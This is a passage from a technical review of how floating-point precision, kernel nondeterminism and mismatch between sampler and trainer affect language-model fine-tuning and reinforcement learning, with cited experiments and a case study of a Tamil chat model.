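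An extreme case comes from ternary language models, whose main weights are all −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. Training adjusts a finer hidden value behind each weight, and the weight changes only when the hidden value crosses a threshold. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, fine-tuned Microsoft's BitNet 2B-4T on math problems with the hidden values in BF16. All the ternary weights were the same at the end as at the start, but accuracy rose by 56 points when only answers in the trained format counted. Under a looser rule that takes the last number in the answer, it rose by about 5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The model had mostly learned the format, and must have done so through its other parameters. With stochastic rounding or compensated summation, the ternary weights did change, and accuracy was within a preset margin of four points of FP32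 training. Each method was run only once.

Ordinary language models lose updates too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, first fine-tuned small models with BF16 weights, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. After a switch to FP32 weights, at most one in 100,000 stayed the same. The FP32 runs used 8-bit AdamW, which saves memory by storing the optimizer's two running averages in 8 bits, so storing them this way doesn't freeze the weights. Altaf didn't compare 8-bit AdamW with the 32-bit version, so the experiment can't show whether both produce the same model.

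### The case of Agaram 2.5B

Agaram 2.5B is a Tamil-first chat model that a team of three released in October 2026. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) reports that, after a public preview of an earlier version, the team fine-tuned the model further on examples written to correct its failures. None of the four checkpoints they kept met their requirement for tool use. When they replayed conversations from the preview, they found that the training had fixed some failures and introduced others. An audit then showed that the trainer had updated BF16 weights directly at a small learning rate, and that only about 1 percent of the parameters had changed.

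The team doesn't blame the disappointing result on rounding alone. The audit also found that correction examples made up 27 percent of the data, which may have been too much. If lost updates had been the only problem, the model should have stayed nearly the same, but it developed new failures. Either the 1 percent of parameters that moved were enough to change its behavior noticeably, or some of the new failures were chance variation between replies.

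The next run was the model's first fine-tuning with FP32 master weights. An AI judge rated 44.5 of 100 replies usable, up from 40.5 for the preview version, but the English-to-Tamil translation score fell from 54.3 to 47.6. The run also restarted from the pretrained model and used a new data mix in which only 1.4 percent of the trained tokens were translations, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the master weights.

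### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Rounding errors do the most damage when they have the same sign. If 10,000 errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one error. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 10,000 times the size of one error.

A frozen weight is an example of an error with a consistent sign. As Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, point out, the rounding error on such a weight is exactly the negative of the update, so it always opposes what the model is supposed to learn. Stochastic rounding makes larger errors, but they average to zero. (Their experiments concern reinforcement learning, where even programs with master weights generate answers from a BF16 copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16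 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that this copy lagged 50 to 150 updates behind, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16 for such training.)

Errors with a consistent sign also occur in attention kernels, where master weights don't help because the gradient itself is wrong. For more than two years, users reported that the loss suddenly exploded when they pretrained the small language model GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, replayed the same batches in the same order and traced the explosion to one layer. FlashAttention subtracts the highest score in a row before it computes exponentials, so the highest-scoring token gets a provisional weight of exactly 1. When several tokens tied for the highest score and their values were negative, rounding tended to make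 the weighted sum of values too low, in one case −4.719 instead of −4.704. The resulting gradient errors had a similar pattern at every step and built up in the weights.

Qiu and Yao fixed this by subtracting a different number when scores tie. In exact arithmetic the change makes no difference, because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. But in BF16 it prevented the explosion over 600,000 updates.

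In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 450 million weights using FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention, though the program never reported an invalid number.

Part of the cause was that rounding can stop the gradients of the attention scores from adding up to zero. For each query, they should add up to zero because raising every score equally changes nothing. Chen and colleagues give an example with four tokens whose score gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029. The program then multiplies these gradients by the keys. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first entry, the gradient for that entry of the query is −24 instead of zero.

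A known fix for another rounding error in the same kernel stabilized training by stopping the gradient from exploding, but in the affected layers the errors in the query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. Restoring the zero sum after rounding cut the typical error from 219 percent to 0.34 percent and made each training step 4.7 percent slower.

Both attention studies concern pretraining, and errors have much less time to build up in a fine-tuning run of a few hundred updates. But the error that Chen and colleagues describe grows when keys are large and attention is sharply focused, and both conditions developed late in their training. A pretrained model may already have both when fine-tuning begins.

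BF16 also affects packing. With rotary position encodings, restarting the position numbers at each example should make no difference if a mask keeps the examples apart. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding the same number to every position in a text. With Llama 2 7B in BF16, this changed the attention weights, mostly for the first token, and the discrepancy in that token's scores grew with the length of the text. The effect disappeared in FP32.

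They then continued to pretrain the model on rows of 128,000 tokens with a mask between documents. Restarting the positions at each document consistently improved results on a long-context benchmark, though it should have made no difference. They hypothesize that the first token of a document works best at a fixed position. The effect is probably much smaller for short fine-tuning examples.

### Training in eight and four bits

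Formats with fewer than 16 bits have too few values to cover a model's numbers without scaling. The common 4-bit format has one fraction bit and represents only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, therefore gives every block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale and every matrix an additional FP32 scale, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes. NVIDIA's recipe also rounds gradients stochastically, because ordinary rounding adds a bias that slows learning.

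Such recipes don't use the short format everywhere. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models pretrained on up to a trillion tokens recovered their accuracy only when some layers stayed in higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens nearly matched one trained in 8-bit precision but was slightly worse at coding. Switching to BF16 near the end of training narrowed the remaining gap in loss.

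In published results, fine-tuning in 8 bits mostly preserves average scores. *MOSS* (2025) reports that it matched BF16 on models of 7 to 32 billion weights, and *LLMQ* (2025) found no noticeable drop in performance on grade-school math. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model in 8 bits and in BF16, first on 160 billion tokens of text and then by fine-tuning on examples. The loss curves were almost identical in the first stage. After fine-tuning, three of four reasoning scores differed by less than a point, and the fourth was 31.9 with BF16 and 29.5 with 8 bits.

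A gap of that size is hard to interpret without repeated runs. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B three times in BF16 and three times in NVFP4. On two sets of competition math problems, the BF16 runs averaged 60.5 and 47.7, and the NVFP4 runs averaged 62.4 and 46.5. Runs in the same format differed by up to three points, more than the averages of the two formats did.

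*What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on post-training, withdraws a claim about QLoRA that was based on a single seed. QLoRA freezes the original weights in a 4-bit format and trains adapters in higher precision, so the updates never have to fit into four bits. With that seed, BF16 scored 6.7 points higher than the 4-bit version on competition math. Over four seeds, the 4-bit version averaged 52.5 and BF16 averaged 50.0, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 8.5.

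The handbook also describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model with 8-bit and BF16 weights. Fine-tuning changed the model's attention patterns by almost the same amount in both cases. But when the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell by 10.8 points with 8-bit weights and by 23.6 points with BF16. Without repeated runs, we cannot know how much of that difference was chance.

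### Does precision change refusals?

None of these fine-tuning comparisons measured refusals. The closest evidence is indirect because it comes from compressing models after training, when rounding changes the finished weights and training can no longer compensate.

Some of that evidence suggests small average effects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared 8-bit and BF16 versions of one model on 32 benchmarks and found an average difference of less than 0.1 points. That average excluded an instruction-following test on which the 8-bit version gave empty responses 11.7 percent of the time and the BF16 version 10.3 percent. The prompts that produced empty responses differed partly between the two versions. Four-bit compression can affect some skills more than others. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 3.8 points on grade-school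 math and 1.3 points on general knowledge.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) measured how often a compressed model wrongly refused harmless English requests. The rate was 9.6 percent in BF16 and 7.6 and 8.4 percent in two ordinary 4-bit versions. A third version used about as much memory as those two, but gave eight bits to the three layers most involved in refusing and two bits to the six least involved. It wrongly refused 18.8 percent of the time, although it predicted text better than versions made from 40 random plans that divided the bits in the same proportions. Two-bit layers are unusual, but the result shows that good perplexity doesn't guarantee unchanged refusals.

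Converting a fine-tuned model to BF16 can also undo part of what it learned. Sahai and colleagues trained the ternary model Falcon-E 1B in FP32 at a very low learning rate and exported it with the developer's tool, which rounds the hidden values to BF16. After the export, the share of answers in the trained format fell from 97 to 22 percent. Accuracy fell from 59 to 1 percent under the strict rule but only to 47 percent under the looser one. At the developer's recommended learning rate, which is 160 times higher, the export did no detectable harm.

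Lost updates could plausibly weaken rare behaviors more than common ones. Suppose a weight gets a gradient from only one batch in 20, because few examples teach the behavior it affects. Adam's average gradient m is then 1/20 of that gradient, and √v is about 1/√20 of it, so the average step is 0.22 times the learning rate. The largest step, right after the rare batch, is only about half the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, BF16 would then freeze every such weight larger than about 0.002 in magnitude, compared with 0.004 for weights with a steady gradient. If refusals are rare in the data, direct BF16 updates might teach the model to be helpful but leave its refusals weak.

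Agaram's early fine-tuning is consistent with this idea but doesn't confirm it. Those rounds also lacked master weights, and the model still explained how to turn off the security logs on an office laptop when someone asked casually, despite 47 training examples of refusing. But the same training taught the model another uncommon behavior. By the last round, it gave a helpline number in seven of ten test conversations about a personal crisis, up from none two rounds earlier.

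## Kernel nondeterminism: how far do two runs of the same program drift apart?

Master weights keep small updates from vanishing, but every sum in training still involves rounding, so its result depends on the order of the additions. A computer gets 0 when it evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, but 0.1 when it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Even 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart near 10²⁰, so adding 0.1 there changes nothing. Thinking Machines Lab added up four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program returned 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

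Two training runs with the same seed diverge as soon as one sum comes out differently. How far they diverge depends on which operations change their order of addition and on whether later updates enlarge or shrink the difference.

### Why the order changes

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of the additions depends on timing and can differ between runs. Many people have blamed this for language models giving different answers to the same prompt, even when the program always picks the most probable token.

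Thinking Machines Lab argued in its September 2025 essay that thread timing explains almost none of this variation. Its engineers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds, because other ways of dividing the work are just as fast.

The cause was the batch size. When a batch has many rows, each GPU core can sum whole rows by itself. When it has few, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each row's sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. This changes the order of additions for the same row. A server batches requests that arrive at the same moment, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

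To test this, they asked a large Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in image generators. Exact repeats of a run gave identical images, but generating an image in a batch usually changed it.

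The GPU model can also change the result. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give the example of adding four products, 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. NVIDIA's A100 returns the correct sum, 0.002, but its L40S returns 0. The matrix units of different GPU generations add and round by different internal rules, which NVIDIA doesn't fully document.

Software adds to these hardware differences by choosing different kernels on different GPUs. Autotuning programs time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three GPU models. It chose the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine, because some versions were almost equally fast.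 Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a driver update can also change the order of additions.

### Which training operations vary

Unlike inference, training has a backward pass that uses atomic adds. According to Thinking Machines Lab, FlashAttention's backward pass is the only common language-model operation where avoiding them slows computation substantially. Each query's gradient is a sum over many keys. FlashAttention divides this sum among cores, which add their shares in whatever order they finish. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), the ordinary kernels produced bitwise-identical results across runs on at most 8 percent of the input shapes tested.

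*DeepSeek-V4* lists two more operations whose results varied in its training. One occurs in mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, often on other GPUs. When several GPUs send results back to the same place, the order in which they arrive can change the order in which they are added. The other is a matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs, so the kernel splits each sum among cores to keep the GPU busy.

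In fine-tuning, unlike on a public server, the seed determines which examples each batch contains, so a kernel whose order of operations depends on batch size still does the same thing when the developer repeats the run. The order changes when the developer switches an efficiency optimization on or off, because packing or going from micro-batches of eight to four changes the matrix shapes.

Batch-invariant kernels can't fully prevent this drift, because the gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Splitting the batch differently regroups that sum, which can change how it rounds. Two correct setups can therefore each be bitwise reproducible and still produce different results. Almost any efficiency optimization introduces at least a rounding-sized difference, and the growth of such differences during training sets a minimum for how much the optimization changes the final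 model.

Same-seed runs can also differ for reasons other than arithmetic. For example, the chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. A training program that uses this template could train on slightly different text from one day to the next, and the developer might mistake the resulting differences for nondeterminism.

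### How a rounding difference grows

Suppose two runs use plain gradient descent, w ← w − ηg, on identical batches, and one weight differs between them by a small amount δ. After the next update the difference is approximately

δ′ = (1 − ηh)δ

The curvature, h, is how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. In a valley of the loss, h is positive, and the difference shrinks as long as ηh is less than 2. On a ridge, h is negative and the difference grows. If ηh is −0.01, each update multiplies the difference by 1.01. After 478 updates, the length of the fine-tuning run described at the beginning, the difference is 116 times as large, and after 2,000 it is more than 400 million times as large. With many weights, the same formula applies along particular directions, and a model's loss has both valleys and ridges.

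The theory correctly predicts that models without ridges are stable. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained linear classifiers, which have a bowl-shaped loss, and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. No test-set predictions changed. When they added one hidden layer, the accuracy of the trained models varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.28 percentage points.

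But the formula poorly predicts how fast the difference grows over a whole run. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the distance between the weights of disturbed and undisturbed image classifiers throughout training and found that it didn't grow exponentially. They don't know what determines the rate.

Mixed precision can enlarge a difference in a single step. Two master weights of 0.02008056 and 0.02008057 differ by 0.00000001, but they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Their BF16 copies are 0.0200195 and 0.0201416, about 12,000 times as far apart. (Far more often, both round to the same value and the difference temporarily disappears from the forward pass.)

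Adam can do something similar. With bias correction, its first update moves a weight by η·g/(|g| + ε), where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient and ε is usually 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore produces a step of 0.91η. If rounding makes that gradient −10⁻⁷ in a second run, the weight moves just as far in the opposite direction. This may be one reason Kwok and colleagues found training less stable with Adam than with plain gradient descent, although they suspect the shape of the loss instead.

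### From scratch, the drift matches a change of seed

Summers and Dinneen tracked one pair of image classifiers through training. They changed a single weight in the second by one bit, comparable to going from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Three passes took only about 290 updates, fewer than many fine-tuning runs use. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the models scored 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

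They then trained 100 models for each source of randomness, keeping everything else fixed. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger image classifier, training five models per setting. The table shows the standard deviation of each score and how often two models from the same group gave different predictions. The seed column refers to the seed for the starting weights in Summers and Dinneen's results, and to every random choice in those of Zhuang and colleagues.

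| Experiment | Seeds varied | Only kernels varied | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen, image accuracy | 0.23 points | 0.22 points | 0.21 points |
| Summers and Dinneen, image disagreement | 10.7% | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| Summers and Dinneen, text perplexity | 0.20 | not applicable | 0.19 |
| Summers and Dinneen, text disagreement | 17.3% | not applicable | 17.7% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, image accuracy | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | not tested |
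| Zhuang and colleagues, image disagreement | 14.9% | 14.7% | not tested |

When a network is trained from scratch, fixing the seed but leaving the kernels nondeterministic removes almost none of the disagreement between runs. Summers and Dinneen found about the same spread when they varied every source of randomness at once as when they changed a single bit, which suggests that a one-bit change is enough to make runs drift as far apart as they will go.

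The cleanest evidence about addition order comes from an experiment on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which always perform the same operations in the same order. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into one batch and changed only the order of the images within it between runs. In exact arithmetic, every run would have produced the same model, but the trained models disagreed on some predictions. Gradient accumulation makes the same kind of change when it regroups sums.

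Zhuang and colleagues also found that a model's results for one group can vary much more between runs than its overall score. They trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities, in which only 0.8 percent of the images were of men with the attribute it had to detect. Across runs, the rate at which the model missed the attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much as the rate for everyone. The seeds varied in this test too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the kernels. A rate based on few examples also changes more when a single prediction changes.

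The timing of a disturbance also matters, though two results seem to conflict. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start led two classifiers to different solutions, but the same change had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 10 percent of training and still found almost the full spread at the end. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once and kept everything else identical, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue, for example by shuffling the remaining data differently in each run. Kernel nondeterminism also continues throughout a run, but each disturbance is tiny.

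Short training gives differences less time to reach their full size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated the one-weight experiment with short runs, and 7.0 to 7.5 percent of predictions differed between models. After a single pass through the data, varying one of the three sources of randomness it studied produced 25 to 40 percent less variance than varying all three. In full-length training, varying one source produced as much variance as varying all three.

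There is less evidence for language models. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven small models and found that the starting weights affected the loss considerably, while randomness during training affected it very little. Chang and colleagues, who compare identically trained models on jailbreaks, pretrained a 150-million-parameter model twice with the same seed, code and settings. The two runs differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the original developers' run, which used another type of GPU. Changing the hardware therefore seems to have added little to the ordinary variation between runs.

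### Fine-tuning starts from a more stable point

A fine-tuning run starts from weights that are already good and changes them only slightly, so conclusions from networks trained from scratch may not carry over to fine-tuning. Two runs like the one with 478 updates could end at most about 0.01 apart on any weight. This doesn't limit how differently they behave, because fine-tuning works entirely through changes of that size.

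Kwok and colleagues tested this directly. They took a pretrained network, made two copies, added a small disturbance to one and fine-tuned both with identical data in the same order. To judge whether the copies had reached different solutions, they computed the loss of models partway between them:

barrier = max over α of [L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂)]

If both copies have a loss of 0.1 and the loss on the path between them peaks at 1.5 halfway, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier near zero means the two copies ended in the same valley.

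Pretrained image networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. Language models were less predictable. When BERT was fine-tuned, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when OLMo was fine-tuned on grade-school math. The researchers suspect that BERT's final version had overfitted its pretraining data, which it had seen about 100 times. Few current models repeat their data that often, but the OLMo result suggests that overfitting may not be the only cause.

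In both language models, earlier and larger disturbances led to higher barriers. Rounding differences occur from the first update but are the smallest possible disturbances, so this result doesn't show how much harm they do. Even a barrier of zero doesn't guarantee equal behavior, because two models in the same valley can give different answers to individual questions. The distance between the weights is no better a guide, since it had little or no correlation with the barrier in fine-tuned language models, although the two were closely related in image models trained from scratch.

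In a short fine-tuning run, the seed probably has a larger effect than the kernels, because a new seed puts different examples in the first batch, which changes the gradient far more than rounding does. If the run is long and unstable enough, runs with the same seed drift as far apart as runs with different seeds, as they did in the experiments that trained from scratch. If it is shorter or more stable, same-seed runs should stay closer together, but none of these studies fine-tuned a current language model enough times to measure how much closer. Chang and colleagues confirm only that their post-training runs with the same starting model, seed and division of work among GPUs didn't produce bitwise identical results.

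A developer could measure this drift by fine-tuning a model five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. Comparing how often the resulting models give the same answer would be more sensitive than comparing their average scores. The developer would also need to test all the models under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues cite a measurement in which the accuracy of one model with seven billion weights changed by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU model. Two identical fine-tuned models could show such a gap if tested on different machines.

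### What determinism costs

Making the attention gradient repeatable now adds fairly little training time. The simplest method makes the cores wait their turn to add their shares in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) reports that this can reduce the speed of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. *DASH* rearranges the work so that cores spend less time waiting, which makes the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* uses a sum whose result doesn't depend on the order in which the cores finish. With it, the time for a complete training step of a Llama model with one billion weights was within 0.5 percent of the time with ordinary kernels. The model's loss was 3.946, within the other kernels' range of 3.939 to 3.951.

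*FoldAttention* and the deterministic versions of FlashAttention also give the same attention gradients whether an example is alone, in a batch or packed with others. A packed run can still differ from an unpacked one, because it sums the weight gradients in a different order.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes how its developers made a whole training system deterministic. In the attention backward pass, each core writes to its own buffer, and the program then adds the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, the program sets the token order in advance and gives each sending GPU separate space for its results. The narrow matrix multiplication saves its partial sums and adds them in a second kernel. The developers also replaced NVIDIA's closed matrix library with their own batch-invariant one, which they say matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. They call the overall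 slowdown minimal but don't give a figure.

Batch invariance can cause a larger slowdown in text generation. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant matrix multiplication was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output cut a server's speed by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. *LLM-42* instead generates text with fast kernels, checks it with fixed-order ones and redoes any part that doesn't match. *Detent* keeps several batch-invariant kernels, chooses between them without regard to batch size, and reports speed close to normal.

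Getting the same bits on different GPU models is harder because their matrix units give different results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that performs every operation in the same order on all hardware. With RepOps, large matrix multiplications took less than 30 percent longer, but training a Llama model with one billion weights on an A100 took about 60 percent longer. The goal is to let a customer check that a company did the training it was paid to do.

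More recent methods are meant to reduce this slowdown. Cooper and colleagues avoid the matrix units and use ordinary multiply-and-add instructions. A public standard specifies exactly how these instructions round. Their kernels produced bit-identical results across three GPU generations in all seven test cases. They run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method that also computes in 32 bits, but they cover only the linear layers during inference.

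Yang and colleagues show that a GPU can add numbers in a fixed order without leaving cores idle. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven rounds. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, takes only three, and the order can still be the same every time. When they built this pattern into a widely used GPU compiler, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of their unrestricted speed. They also matched the results of NVIDIA's closed matrix library bit for bit on NVIDIA's two latest GPU generations, except where a bug they found in the library affected the output. Badash and colleagues leave the GPU's kernels unchanged and imitate its matrix units on an ordinary processor, so an auditor who knows which GPU did the work can check the results exactly.

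### Repeatable but not representative

A deterministic run can still be unrepresentative of its training method. Suppose a developer trains once with packing and once without, using the same seed and deterministic kernels, and the scores are 71 and 74. Repeating both runs ten times gives 71 and 74 every time, so the repeats add no information about how scores vary across seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the three-point gap could easily be chance.

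Using the same seed for both runs doesn't make the comparison fair either. Packing changes which examples share an update, so the two runs take different paths from the first step, just as they would with different seeds.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety because a model's treatment of small groups can change from one run to the next. Determinism would let a developer test a model, retrain it and know that the tests still apply. But it wouldn't make the tested model better at handling those groups, and the next change to the data or software would produce another arbitrary model. Summers and Dinneen tried to reduce the variation by averaging the predictions of two models. This lowered disagreement between separately trained systems from 10.7 to 6.9 percent but required twice as much training.

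Developers with limited compute may have to choose between repeatability and running more seeds. At a 60 percent overhead, five runs with RepOps take as much compute as eight ordinary ones, and the average of eight runs has a standard error about a fifth smaller than the average of five. A deterministic attention kernel that lengthens each step by 0.5 percent barely reduces the number of runs, so a developer who needs repeatable results on only one type of GPU can usually have them without giving up seeds.

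## Reinforcement learning: what happens when training and sampling compute different probabilities?

Reinforcement learning usually combines two programs, a sampler and a trainer. The sampler, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates an answer one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once, so they compute slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. Making each program repeatable doesn't remove this difference.

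The difference is sometimes large enough to change which token is most probable. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The sampler, which always picked the most probable token, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the trainer gave its highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break instead of "that".

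Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss uses only the trainer's probabilities, but the basic update formula of reinforcement learning assumes that the trainer and the sampler compute the same probabilities.

### The probability ratio and how to correct for it

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trainer gives to answer y after prompt x, and μ(y|x) the probability that the sampler gives to it. Each is a product over the answer's T tokens, so their ratio is also a product:

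ρ = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

If the programs agree, every factor is 1. If every factor is 1.001, a difference of 0.1 percent, the ratio for a 2,000-token answer is 1.001²⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4. If each difference is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the differences mostly cancel. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √2,000 ≈ 0.045, so the ratio is typically within 5 percent of 1. For a 20,000-token answer, the ratio is about 480 million if every difference goes up, and typically within 15 percent of 1 if the directions are random.

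Real errors aren't fully independent, partly because the sampler more often picks tokens whose probability it overestimates. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured a sampler that computed in 8 bits. Its log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by only about 0.02 per token, but on long answers the ratio was off by a factor of about 7,000.

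The mismatch can change the trainer's weights even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the trainer gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.50 each, the sampler gives them 0.52 and 0.48, and every answer gets the same positive score. Sampling the first token pushes its raw score (logit) up by 0.5, and sampling the second pushes it down by 0.5. These pushes should cancel, but they leave an average drift of 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. Li and colleagues explain that drift moves the trainer toward the sampler where answers score well and away from it where they score badly. Copying the new weights to the sampler doesn't end the drift, because the two still round differently.

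Importance weighting removes the drift by multiplying each token's gradient by its ratio. The weights here are 0.50/0.52 and 0.50/0.48, and the two pushes cancel again. But weighting tokens separately ignores how the sampler also changed the probability of the preceding text. Using the ratio for the whole answer corrects this too, but that ratio can be so large that a few answers dominate the update. Developers therefore cap large weights or discard the answers that have them, which brings back some of the error.

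*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that without correction the gradient error is at most a constant times T², where T is the number of tokens. One factor of T comes from summing errors over the tokens, and the other from the growing difference in the text that precedes each token.

### The case for FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, an October 2025 paper from Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, argues that BF16 is the main cause of the mismatch. FP16 rounds more finely, so the training and sampling programs stay closer as errors pass through the layers. BF16's wider range matters less in fine-tuning because pretraining has already settled how large the weights and activations are.

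The team first checked that the format barely affects the model's score before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 29.9 on the AIME 2024 math competition in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32. But when the trainer recomputed the probabilities of answers the sampler had written, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

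Their main experiment used problems the model could learn to solve. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in a standard math dataset and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy on these training problems, and they set the pass mark at about 95 percent. They ran the test in two separate training programs, verl and Oat.

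In BF16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73 percent in verl and 84 percent in Oat before collapsing. Capping per-token weights raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent, but training still collapsed. Discarding answers with a large whole-answer ratio kept training stable, but learning was slow and stopped at 95 percent. FP16 training reached 99 percent and scored 39 on AIME 2024, compared with 34 for the stable BF16 method. In FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically, and even the simplest importance-weighted update worked.

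The team then trained in BF16 but sampled in FP32, which made training fully stable but made sampling take nearly three times as long. FP16 also did better than BF16 in tests with a 14-billion-weight model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model from the Llama family. With LoRA, BF16 training collapsed after about 600 updates, but FP16 training didn't.

Before a collapse, the team observed that some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both used the same weights. A gap this large is hard to explain by rounding alone, so something in the model must have amplified the rounding errors. The team suspects a bias in the optimization.

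### Training with identical probabilities

Removing the mismatch entirely is the most direct way to test whether it causes collapse. Thinking Machines Lab did this with a Qwen model of about eight billion weights, trained on math problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The lab compared three runs and tracked the KL divergence between sampler and trainer. This divergence is the average of log(μ/π) over sampled tokens, and it is zero if the two programs agree.

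Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the loss and the divergence both spiked around update 318. With importance weights, training went smoothly, and the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. Training also went smoothly with bit-identical programs, where the divergence was exactly zero. Exact agreement was therefore sufficient for stability in this setting, but not necessary.

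*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives stronger evidence that the mismatch itself harms training. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, and compares it with vLLM on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The algorithm makes only one update per set of answers. After update 280, the validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM but continued to rise with VeXact, reaching 0.534.

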